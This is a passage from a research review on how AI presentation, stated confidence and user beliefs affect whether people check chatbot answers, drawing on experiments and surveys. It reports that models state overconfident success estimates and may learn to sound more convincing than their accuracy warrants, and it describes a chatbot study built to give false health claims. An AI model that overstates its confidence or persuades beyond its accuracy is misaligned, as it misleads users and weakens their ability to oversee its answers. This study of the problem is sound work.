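The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their discrimination scores. The table also includes results from a second experiment, in which the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small version) |
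|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

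With ordinary explanations, readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they were also far too confident. On the trivia questions, the calibration gap nearly disappeared, but the discrimination gap was the largest of the three. The discrimination gap matters more for deciding which answers to check, because a reader who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can only check at random.

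The calibration figures may exaggerate how overconfident people are in everyday use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The small GPT-4o model got 85% right in a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. A reader who expected it to be right 85% of the time would have been about right on ordinary trivia but looked overconfident in the experiment.

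#### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, the researchers gave another 179 people explanations that varied in length and in how much confidence they expressed. The longest had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, the short ones had 34, and the briefest had about nine, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at judging whether it was right. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence, and the statistical test favoured no real difference. This is probably the best evidence that polished answers escape checking, because the researchers varied the length themselves and the extra text raised confidence without improving judgement.

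It's reasonable to be reassured by reasons, since people who can give good ones are often right. But the researchers told each model what its answer was before asking for an explanation, so the model gave reasons for that answer whether it was right or wrong. An explanation might be more informative if the model worked through the problem before answering.

#### Wording that matches the model's confidence

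The explanations in the second experiment began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People were more confident when the statement expressed more certainty, whichever model had answered.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the phrases reflected the model's confidence, by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept ratings of "not sure" answers if the model gave its answer a probability of 65% or less, and ratings of "sure" answers if it gave more than 75%. Among the ratings they kept, both gaps were smaller for all three models. On the trivia questions, readers were better calibrated than the model.

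The true benefit may be somewhat smaller, because nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.694 for the best pair of cut-offs and 0.589 for ordinary explanations. The explanations also differed in more than tone, since those that expressed doubt often gave reasons for it. One began by doubting answer A and concluded that D was correct.

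Matched wording didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, but the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much when someone has no better answer and no way to find one. An everyday user could look it up, so matched wording might well help people choose what to check, but the experiments didn't test that.

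### False health advice from a friendly chatbot

A chatbot's manner can also affect how credible it seems. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran an online experiment with 477 people in which an AI assistant gave false information in styles that varied in how conversational they were. McVerry (2026), writing for Penn State University in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that the researchers told participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a prepared list and then rated the chatbot's credibility. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

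People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar found that its style increased trust by weakening the negative side of the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. That belief has very little to do with whether a claim such as "ginger cures cancer" is true, so participants seem to have treated a sign of social skill as a sign of accuracy.

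The researchers also tested ways to prompt people to check the answer. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a verification button before continuing, some had an optional button, and the rest had none of these. According to McVerry, nearly half of those with the optional button used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, so the warning icon alone did not reduce it.

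People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with. The required button avoids that problem because everyone in that group had to click it. But every answer in the experiment was false, so less trust was always an improvement. Researchers would also have to test the buttons with true answers to find out whether the buttons make people better judges or just more suspicious.

More than half of the people with the optional button didn't click it, although a click takes almost no effort. That doesn't fit the effort explanation very well. But they had little reason to care, since they had picked a question from someone else's list and weren't going to act on the answer.

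### Documents, code and tools

Conversation records suggest that people check less when AI produces something that looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. A Claude model classified whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

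| What the user did | With an artifact (1,209 conversations) | Without one (8,621 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Clarified the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Specified a format | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Refined the result over several exchanges | 94.1% | 84.5% |

Fact checking was 3.7 percentage points (about 40%) less common in conversations with artifacts. With samples of this size, the gap is too large to be due to chance. But visible fact checking was rare in both groups. If users had checked facts as often with artifacts as without them, about 45 more of the 9,830 conversations would have included a check. More than 8,900 contained no visible check, and most of those had no artifact.

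Users who received artifacts gave Claude more direction and were more likely to refine the result, so they weren't generally less engaged. Across the whole sample, users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of the conversations in which they refined its work and in 3.2% of the others. Users who received artifacts would therefore be expected to question Claude's reasoning more often, if anything, but they did so less often.

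But this is a correlation, and Anthropic offers several explanations for it. Users may treat work as finished because it looks finished. They may ask for artifacts when facts matter less, such as when they are designing a screen layout rather than writing a legal analysis. Or they may check the work outside the conversation. The conversation may not show that a programmer ran Claude's code and saw it crash, or that someone opened a cited article in another tab or asked a colleague to read a draft.

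Effort could explain the pattern too, because a long document takes longer to check than a short reply. To isolate the effect of polish, researchers would have to give people the same content as plain text and as a finished document, and record everything they did to check it. The people in Anthropic's sample are also probably more comfortable with AI than most people.

### A model's stated confidence

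Users who distrust a polished answer might look for expressions of doubt in it. Steyvers and colleagues found that people respond to such expressions, but a chatbot's ordinary wording doesn't reliably reflect how likely its answer is to be right.

They suggest two possible reasons, both conjectures. Developers train models on the preferences of human raters, who tend to like long and detailed explanations, so the models may learn to be more convincing than they should be. And once a model has given an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

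More recent evidence suggests that models also overestimate their chance of success when asked for it directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, although most were better than chance at predicting which ones. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

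In a second test, the researchers offered each model a series of nine programming jobs. A model gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and it could decline any job. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each one. Some models, including several versions of Claude Sonnet, learned to decline more jobs after failing a few. But even on the ninth job, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was above 50%.

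In the third test, ten models tried to fix faults in real software, a longer task, and estimated their chance of success after each step. As the work progressed, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reason at length before answering were no better at predicting their success. Barkan and colleagues also mention two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering a question than before. That is a problem for chatbot users, who normally see a statement of confidence only once the model has answered.

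These tests used numerical estimates on programming tasks, so their results may not apply well to phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" in a chat about tax. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and later models may be better calibrated.

Confidence estimates can all be too high and still be in roughly the right order, so this need not conflict with Ahuja's tests, in which citations and stated confidence usually let a reviewer skip about half the output. Suppose a tool states 95% confidence in ten answers and 80% in another ten, when the true success rates are 85% and 60%. A user with time for only ten checks would do better to check the second group, which the tool's estimates correctly rank as less reliable.

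A user who takes the stated figures literally could still check too few answers. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an answer is worth checking when its chance of error is above 12.5%. The figures imply error rates of 5% and 20%, so this user would skip the first ten answers. The actual error rate for those ten is 15%, and all 20 answers are worth checking. Stated confidence can therefore help a user decide which answers to check first, but it is a poor guide to when to stop checking.

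### Whether presentation changes belief or replaces it

Much of this evidence fits the idea that presentation affects checking by changing people's beliefs. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, longer explanations and more confident wording raised people's estimates of the chance that the answer was right (1 − p in the checking rule). In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a conversational style changed what people thought of the machine. The belief and presentation explanations therefore overlap, though the first is about what people expect of AI on a kind of task and the second is about what they think of a particular answer.

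Presentation does less to explain why people check some kinds of answer and not others. A chatbot is about as fluent when it gives a sum as when it gives a reference, so its fluency may lower suspicion of both. If so, the invented user with 50 sums and 50 references would still use all 30 checks on sums, as they did when they became twice as suspicious. Fluency could matter more if the number of checks were not fixed. If it halved the share of sums that the user expects to be wrong, from 20% to 10%, that share would fall below the 12.5% threshold and the user would stop checking sums as well. Fluency would then reduce checking, but the user's mistaken idea that sums are riskier than references would still come from their beliefs about AI.

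The exception is when one kind of answer looks more finished than another. An invented reference can have authors, a title, a journal and a year in the standard format, so it may contain nothing that looks odd. The working for a sum at least gives the reader steps to follow.

#### A warm style and the decision to check

If presentation replaced belief, people would decide what to check mainly by how each answer looked, whatever they thought of chatbots. Yazan and colleagues tested one aspect of this with 199 people. Each person answered six multiple-choice factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The page already showed a chatbot's answer to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while the rest saw the same content in a warmer style, with emojis, "Amazing question!" at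 the start and an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could ask the chatbot questions, search the web or use another source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

Neither the chatbot's warm style nor the accuracy of its answer clearly affected whether people questioned it or opened other sources. The differences between people were much larger. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to open ordinary websites, which fits the belief explanation.

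Yazan and colleagues asked about difficulty after each question and about trust at the end, so some of these beliefs may have resulted from checking. For example, someone who finds a website that contradicts the chatbot may decide that the question was hard for it. The experiment also varied only the warmth of the answers. All of them were short and fluent and contained working links, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have checked a clumsy answer more often.

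People seemed more likely to agree with wrong answers when the chatbot was warm. Their odds of agreeing were about twice as high as with the neutral chatbot, although the true effect could be anything from very small to nearly fourfold. They did not clearly give fewer right answers, probably because some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one. If the effect is real, a warm style may make people more likely to side with the chatbot when they are unsure what to believe, without stopping them from checking.

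#### When people know little about the subject

Steyvers and colleagues found no good evidence that presentation matters only to people who know little about the subject. People who rated their knowledge of a subject above 50% were not clearly better than others at telling GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones (0.600, compared with 0.579). But self-ratings are a weak measure of knowledge, and the questions were so hard that few participants could have been real experts.

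In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. They may have known just enough for the answer to sound right. But the researchers asked about familiarity only after each answer, so people may instead have felt familiar with the topic because they had just read a clear explanation of it. Neither experiment tested the effect of style on people who firmly believed that AI is weak at the task, so neither shows whether a good enough presentation can override an accurate belief.

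## Whether beliefs about AI's weak points predict what people check

The three explanations often account for the same missed error, but they predict different choices about which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot has supplied a total and a reference for a report, and the user thinks chatbots are good at finding sources and bad at sums. If checking depends on beliefs, the user will check the total. If it depends on effort, they will check whichever takes less time, or whichever would do more harm if it were wrong. If it depends on presentation, they will check whichever looks odd, such as a reference with no year.

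| Explanation | Answers that people check | What would make them check other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Kinds of answer they think AI often gets wrong | Learning where AI fails |
| Effort | Answers that are quick to check or costly to get wrong | Quicker checks or higher stakes |
| Presentation | Answers that look odd, hesitant or unfinished | Different wording or layout |

Some evidence supports the belief explanation. People say they check particular kinds of answer, and in one experiment they were more likely to look elsewhere when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. But most of the evidence comes from surveys, which probably overstate how much people check. None of the studies below recorded how people divide their checks between kinds of answer.

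### What people say they always check

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people from technology-oriented online communities. More than half were aged 18 to 24, 70% were students, and about three-quarters were in computing or engineering. Two-thirds used a chatbot every day.

Participants rated their agreement with one statement about trust and one about checking, each on a five-point scale. Of these participants, 37% agreed with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers", and 67% agreed with "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Pyae concludes that frequent users check answers routinely, whether or not they distrust the chatbot.

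The null result is a little sensitive to which respondents are included. Someone who gives every statement the same rating will seem to trust chatbots and check them to the same degree, which pushes the correlation upwards. When Pyae left out five people who had done this, the correlation became −0.12 (p = 0.14), which is consistent with no relationship but also with a weak tendency for people who trust chatbots more to check them less.

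The belief explanation is about why people check some kinds of answer more than others, not about general trust. Another of Pyae's questions, about which kinds of output people "always verify", is more relevant.

| Kind of output | Share who say they always check it |
|---|---|
| Factual content | 68.0% |
| Numbers | 51.6% |
| Work-related output | 47.7% |
| Creative ideas | 36.6% |

Only 8.5% said they rarely check anything. Users who thought of a chatbot as a database would have little reason to check facts most often, so these users may understand how chatbots work better than the public does. But the effort explanation could also account for this order. A fact is usually quick to look up, it isn't obvious how to check a creative idea, and mistakes at work can be expensive. The categories also overlap, since a sales figure in a report for a manager belongs to the first three.

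The participants' own accounts give the belief explanation more support. When asked what made them trust or doubt a chatbot, they most often mentioned mathematical errors and invented references. One person always rechecked calculations because chatbots had made mistakes in calculus and discrete mathematics. Another remembered a chatbot confidently giving the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger.

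This is how beliefs ought to guide checking, because someone who remembers a failure then checks the same kind of answer next time. The memory of invented references is still a useful guide, though the memory of bad mathematics may be out of date. But Pyae doesn't report whether the people who remembered invented references were the ones who checked references, and the survey didn't list references as a separate kind of output.

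### What a browser extension recorded

Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record participants' checks instead of asking about them. The extension logged the address of each tab that participants looked at, from the first question to the last. The researchers classified each address as either an AI source, such as another chatbot or an AI search summary, or an ordinary website. The extension didn't record what people read or typed, and participants could delete addresses from the list before sharing it.

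Most people who started the survey quit after the introduction, and the researchers think the extension put them off. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient or relaxed about privacy. They also had a "Web Search" button beside the chatbot to remind them that they could look elsewhere. The share who opened an ordinary website for every question, 41%, is therefore probably higher than it would be in everyday life.

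When participants rated a question one standard deviation harder for the chatbot, the odds that they had opened an ordinary website were about 1.5 times as high (p = 0.007). This is the most direct evidence that people check where they think AI is weak. They were not clearly more likely to open another AI source, which makes sense if they thought other chatbots would also get the question wrong.

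This result rests on fairly few people, however, because only 54 of the 199 participants opened ordinary websites for some questions and not for others. The analysis also combines two patterns. One person may check only the questions that seem hard for the chatbot, while another thinks they are all hard and checks every one. Both patterns would produce the result, but only the first would show people using their beliefs to choose which answers to check. And because all six questions asked for obscure facts, the experiment doesn't test whether people check references more than sums.

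People's beliefs about which questions were hard for the chatbot did little to help them find its errors. People who thought a question was hard for it rejected its wrong answers more often, but they also rejected more of its right ones. Their difficulty ratings were a better predictor of whether they agreed with the chatbot than its accuracy was.

#### Trust, warmth and chatbot literacy

Yazan and colleagues found that general trust predicted visits to ordinary websites much more strongly than believed difficulty did. This seems to contradict Pyae's null result, but the two studies measured different things. Yazan and colleagues compared answers to four questions about trust in chatbots as a source of information with recorded behaviour, while Pyae compared two single ratings.

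The lack of a clear effect of warmth is only weak evidence against the presentation explanation, because the estimate is very imprecise. The data are consistent with a warm style either cutting the odds of opening an ordinary website by nine-tenths or tripling them.

Chatbot literacy, measured by participants' own ratings of how well they knew seven AI-related terms and ideas, did not predict checking either. But when the chatbot was wrong, each additional standard deviation of literacy was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of choosing the right answer. The researchers suggest that people who know more about chatbots don't check more often but are better at judging what they find. If so, literacy would raise d in the checking rule, the chance that a check exposes an error, without changing how often people think a check is worthwhile.

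People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, so it matters to distinguish checking from finding errors. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) similarly reports a correlation of only 0.03 between using a checking tactic and getting the right answer, based on 88 search sessions by 22 people. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which websites often disagree or mislead, so a careful participant could easily find a page that repeated the chatbot's mistake.

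### How often people say they check

Larger surveys have asked how often people check, with very different results. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany or Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. They recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, and two-thirds were women. Among those who used language models, 38% said they always verify the information, 51% that they do so selectively, and 11% that they don't.

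*Alignment Debt* covers 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, recruited mainly through social media. They were even younger than Pyae's participants, with 95% under 35, and 85% had gone beyond secondary school. 84.6% said they cross-check AI answers, most often with Google. That figure includes anyone who named at least one outside source they use for checking, however rarely.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) has the best sample of the three. It surveyed 1,000 American adults in May 2025. The polling firm YouGov chose the sample to resemble the adult population in gender, age, race and education, but included only people who used AI at least once a month. Of the 1,000, 14 said they always verified answers and 39 said they never did.

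| Survey | Always check | Check sometimes | Never check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryser and colleagues (mostly Germany and Switzerland) | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Warren and colleagues (United States) | 1.4% | 94.7% | 3.9% |
| *Alignment Debt* (Kenya and Nigeria) | No figure | 84.6% check at all | About 15% |

It's hard to believe that Germans and Swiss are 27 times as likely as Americans to check everything, and the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and talking to an expert. People would find it harder to claim perfect diligence on those questions than on a general one about whether they verify information. Ryser and colleagues themselves cite an industry survey in which only 27% of people in Germany said they verify AI content.

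#### Stakes, odd answers and past mistakes

The surveys provide more evidence about why people check than about which kinds of answer they check. A quarter of the participants in the study by Ryser and colleagues said that whether they check depends on the consequences of a mistake. One would verify information for a university essay, while others didn't bother to check general knowledge. In the American survey, 39% said that an important or high-stakes subject prompts them to check, and 52% said they check before passing information on to others. These answers fit the effort explanation best, since people are willing to do more work when more depends on the answer.

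Some people also check when an answer seems wrong or strange, as the presentation explanation predicts. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' study checked more when a wrong answer would matter more, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed illogical. Most participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment also mentioned intuition. Someone relying on such impressions would miss an invented reference that was perfectly formatted.

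*Alignment Debt* comes closest to linking checking with beliefs about errors. Among people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5% said they check, compared with 80.8% of the others. But missing sources was by far the most common of these complaints, and someone can want sources without thinking the answers are wrong. People who check more will also notice more errors, so the checking may have led to the complaint. People who complained of slow or weak connections were somewhat less likely to check (80.7%, compared with 87.2% of the others), as the effort explanation predicts, but this difference could be due to chance.

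### How far self-reports can be trusted

People may not know how often they check. *The efficiency-gain illusion*, by Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with a related habit, using AI for simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a misspelt word. One group, asked whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, chose AI for 33% of the tasks. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available on the page and used it for 47%. The gap was wider on the easier versions, at 20% against 38%.

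These were separate samples, so the study can't show that any individual was wrong about their own behaviour. The first group also answered a hypothetical question, while the second had a chatbot directly below the answer box. The study measured use of AI, which is a different habit from checking it. Still, it shows that what people say they would do with AI can differ from what similar people do by 14 percentage points, even for tasks that take a few minutes at most.

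In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 participants how they used AI for personal questions, then had an AI model classify the chat histories the participants donated. Only 12 correctly named the kind of request they made most often. Asking AI to make a decision for them was the most common kind in the histories, but participants ranked it third. Asking it for perspectives to weigh up came second in their ranking but second to last in the histories.

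The AI model could have misclassified some messages, but nearly all the participants accepted the results as accurate. They seem to have remembered their more thoughtful uses better than their other uses. Checking also sounds thoughtful, so if the same bias applies, surveys will overstate how much people check.

#### Claimed and recorded checks

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 Americans with university degrees eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong by design. Participants could check the answers by opening the AI's links or using a search panel on the page, and the software recorded both. After each question, participants also reported which sources they had used.

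The 48 participants who did not see estimates of the AI's uncertainty said they had searched the internet for 48% of the right answers and 57% of the wrong ones. The software recorded searches for only about 34% of all the answers. This gap doesn't prove that participants exaggerated, because some may have searched in another window, which the software would probably have missed. Reported and recorded use of the AI's own links were much closer, at around half of the answers in each case.

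Half is a high rate for opening links. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over or clicked the references less than 25% of the time on every system tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Yet reviewing the chatbot's sources was one of the most common checks people reported to Warren and colleagues.

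Two other studies contain similar mismatches. Ryser and colleagues noticed that some people who claimed to verify everything also admitted to relying on AI summaries uncritically. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 115 people said they check under certain conditions, but only 54 opened ordinary websites for some questions and not for others. Some of the rest may have used AI sources selectively, or found that their conditions applied to every question or to none.

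Recorded behaviour can understate how often people check. The Claude conversations, for example, don't include searches made in another tab. The true rate of checking in everyday use is probably between the rate people report in surveys and the rate found in chat records.

Self-reports could still show what people check most. If people exaggerate all their checks equally, the order in Pyae's survey, with facts first and creative ideas last, would be right even though the percentages are too high. But people may exaggerate most about the answers they feel they ought to check. Facts would then come first partly because many people have heard that chatbots make them up.

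### The missing experiment

Beliefs about AI probably have some influence on whether people check its answers. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggests this, as do the failures that Pyae's participants remembered. It is still unclear whether those beliefs lead people to check some kinds of answers more than others, because Dreyfuss and Raux measured beliefs about particular tasks but didn't record checks, and the studies that recorded checks used only one kind of question or didn't measure beliefs beforehand.

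The study by Villavicencio and colleagues is a good starting point for an experiment that would settle whether these beliefs predict checking, because it controlled which answers were wrong and recorded what participants checked. Participants who saw no uncertainty estimates did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. But they were less confident in the wrong answers and accepted 47% of them, compared with 82% of the right ones. Their checks, though spread fairly evenly, may therefore have exposed some of the errors. Every question was medical, however, so the study could not show whether people neglect to check a kind of answer that they wrongly think is safe.

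A better experiment would first ask people how many out of 100 AI answers they expect to be wrong for each of several kinds of answer, such as sums, references, quotations and summaries. It would ask this at least a week before the main task, among questions on other subjects. Asking after the task, as Yazan and colleagues did, lets the checks influence the beliefs, while asking immediately before it might remind people to check.

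In the main task, each participant could prepare a short report using 40 AI answers, ten of each kind. All participants would get the same number of planted errors, but most would be in the sums for half the participants and in the references for the other half. A person who distrusts sums would then be right in only one group. If people in both groups checked the kinds of answer they had said they distrusted, their beliefs would be guiding their checking even when the errors were elsewhere.

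The researchers could test the other explanations by varying one thing at a time. Within each kind of answer, they could randomly choose some answers to take ten seconds to check and others to take a minute. They could show some answers in polished form and others as plain text with the same content. To test whether beliefs cause the checking, they could also tell a random half of the participants how often the AI gets each kind of answer wrong. If those participants checked more references after learning that references were the weak point, the belief explanation would have much better support than it has now.

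Participants would need a limit on the number of checks, perhaps 12 for the 40 answers, because people who check everything or nothing don't show which answers they would prioritize. But a limit hides how many answers people would choose to check, and effort might matter most in that choice, so a second group should work without one.

The software would have to record every search, opened page and calculation, and whether each check exposed the error. The planted errors should also be about equally easy to find by checking. Otherwise, people might stop checking references because they learned nothing from the first few checks, and the results would look as if they had trusted the references all along.

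## Whether experience or better models correct the mismatch

Wrong beliefs about AI may not last. On a hopeful view, experience and better models will correct most of the mismatch between what people check and where AI fails. Someone who spends an afternoon looking for an article that an AI cited but that doesn't exist will probably open the next reference, and daily users get many such lessons. Developers also keep releasing better models, which leaves fewer errors to catch.

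Some evidence supports the idea that experience corrects the mismatch. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,503 Americans, most of whom knew that generative AI makes mistakes. Many said they check its output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), some ChatGPT users said they had expected it to be accurate and became cautious after noticing errors. They had also formed ideas about where it fails, such as on highly specific or technical topics. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, more than half the participants worked out which problems to give to the AI.

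But people can only learn from errors they notice. The invented user who distrusts sums and trusts references would keep checking sums, find an error in about one in 50, and gradually lower their estimate from 20% towards the true 2%. They would never open a reference, so they would still believe that 2% of references are wrong when the true figure is 20%. Unless a bad reference caused visible trouble, after months of checking this user would think both kinds of answer were equally safe.

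Qi and Wang describe a related problem called verification bias, in which people find out whether AI advice was right only when they follow it, so someone who always overrides the advice never learns how good it was. They also mention an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They worked 19% more slowly with the tools, but still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time.

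### Errors that follow a rule

How well people learn where an AI system fails also depends on the pattern of its errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a system's "error boundary" as the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. The study used an assembly-line game to test which boundaries people can learn.

Players had to decide whether each object was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and the player could accept it or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting earned four cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers made it impossible to learn to recognise defects, so players could make money only by learning when Marvin failed.

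In the simplest version, Marvin always failed on objects that fitted a rule, such as small circles, and was right about everything else. Players improved with practice. One player learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. They made most of their wrong decisions in roughly the first 45 rounds. Players earned less when there were two rules to learn, or when objects had more visible features that might have mattered.

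The researchers then made the errors less regular. When Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule but was right about all the others, players still improved. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, players barely improved, and only about half made the best choice even late in the game.

The payoffs may explain part of that failure. When Marvin made errors on both sides of the boundary, accepting an answer outside the rule earned only one cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so players gained little by learning when to trust it. On the other hand, people probably learn less well than these results suggest. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version and dropped the lowest-performing quarter to remove careless workers, which could also have removed slow learners.

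Chatbot errors are usually less regular than any of Marvin's. A user could learn the rough rule that references a chatbot gives from memory are risky, but nothing visible separates the invented ones from the real ones, and other kinds of answer contain errors too. Players also learned immediately whether each decision was right, as in Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, but chatbot users rarely do.

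### When an update breaks what users have learned

A user who has learned where an AI system fails may have to relearn this when the developer changes the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses AI to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. An update then raises its accuracy to 98% but, without the doctor knowing, causes it to make mistakes on elderly patients.

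The test used the same assembly-line game, extended to 150 rounds. Marvin, the AI, was right 80% of the time at first and 85% after an update at round 75. For one group of players, the errors still followed the same rule. For another, the update was compatible, meaning it removed some errors and added no new ones. For the third, it was incompatible because it introduced errors where Marvin had been right before. The compatible update improved the combined results of player and AI, but the incompatible one made them worse than if there had been no update, because players had to learn a new rule.

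An update could greatly reduce a player's earnings even if it makes Marvin more accurate. Suppose a player knows that Marvin fails on all blue squares, which make up a fifth of the objects, and on nothing else. Over 100 rounds, this player computes 20 answers, accepts 80 right ones and earns $3.20. If an update then raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% but moves all its errors to other objects, a player who keeps using the old rule would accept 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earn $0.20. A player who had learned nothing about Marvin's errors and accepted every answer would earn $1.00.

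This is the worst case, and players in the experiment recovered as they learned the new pattern. But the researchers also found that ordinary training can produce incompatible updates. They trained simple models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, then trained new ones on 5,000 examples. They measured compatibility as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also got right. The new models were more accurate in all six comparisons, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%.

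Bansal and colleagues suggest penalizing a new model during training for errors on cases that the old model got right. In their tests, this made updates more compatible, at first with little loss of accuracy. Chatbots differ greatly from these small models, and users would easily notice an update that lost most of a chatbot's right answers. Smaller changes, such as a switch from searching the web to answering from memory, could still mislead them.

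### What regular use teaches

Experience with AI may do little to correct people's beliefs about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 5,154 American adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, and people who used AI every day scored 49%. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than knowledge.

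These scores are close to the 50% that someone would get by guessing between "accurate" and "inaccurate", although people who could also answer "don't know" might score lower without being misinformed. The sample came from an online panel, not a random selection of the public, so small differences mean little. The survey also didn't follow individuals over time, so it can't show that using AI made anyone more confident, since confident people may use it more.

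The quiz is also an indirect test of what matters for checking. In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who understood the assistant better caught fewer of its mistakes. Conversely, an accountant might fail a quiz about how language models work but know which of their own spreadsheets a chatbot gets wrong. The survey therefore gives good reason to doubt daily users' confidence, but it is weaker evidence about whether they check the right answers.

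*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* measured more directly whether doctors notice that an AI system has become unreliable. Its 48 participants worked with a diagnostic AI whose reliability declined over four blocks of cases. Afterwards, only six (12.5%) mentioned the decline without prompting, and when asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed it. Their average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03, so they may have learned something that they couldn't describe. But among those who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's recommendation, confidence in that first diagnosis also fell, although their unaided performance had not worsened, so some of them may have blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes.

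#### A month with a fact-checking chatbot

Regular use can also weaken the skills people need for checking. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people who judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that participants were 21% more accurate when they could discuss an item with an AI chatbot. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15 percentage points lower than before the study, although about a quarter of them felt they were getting better.

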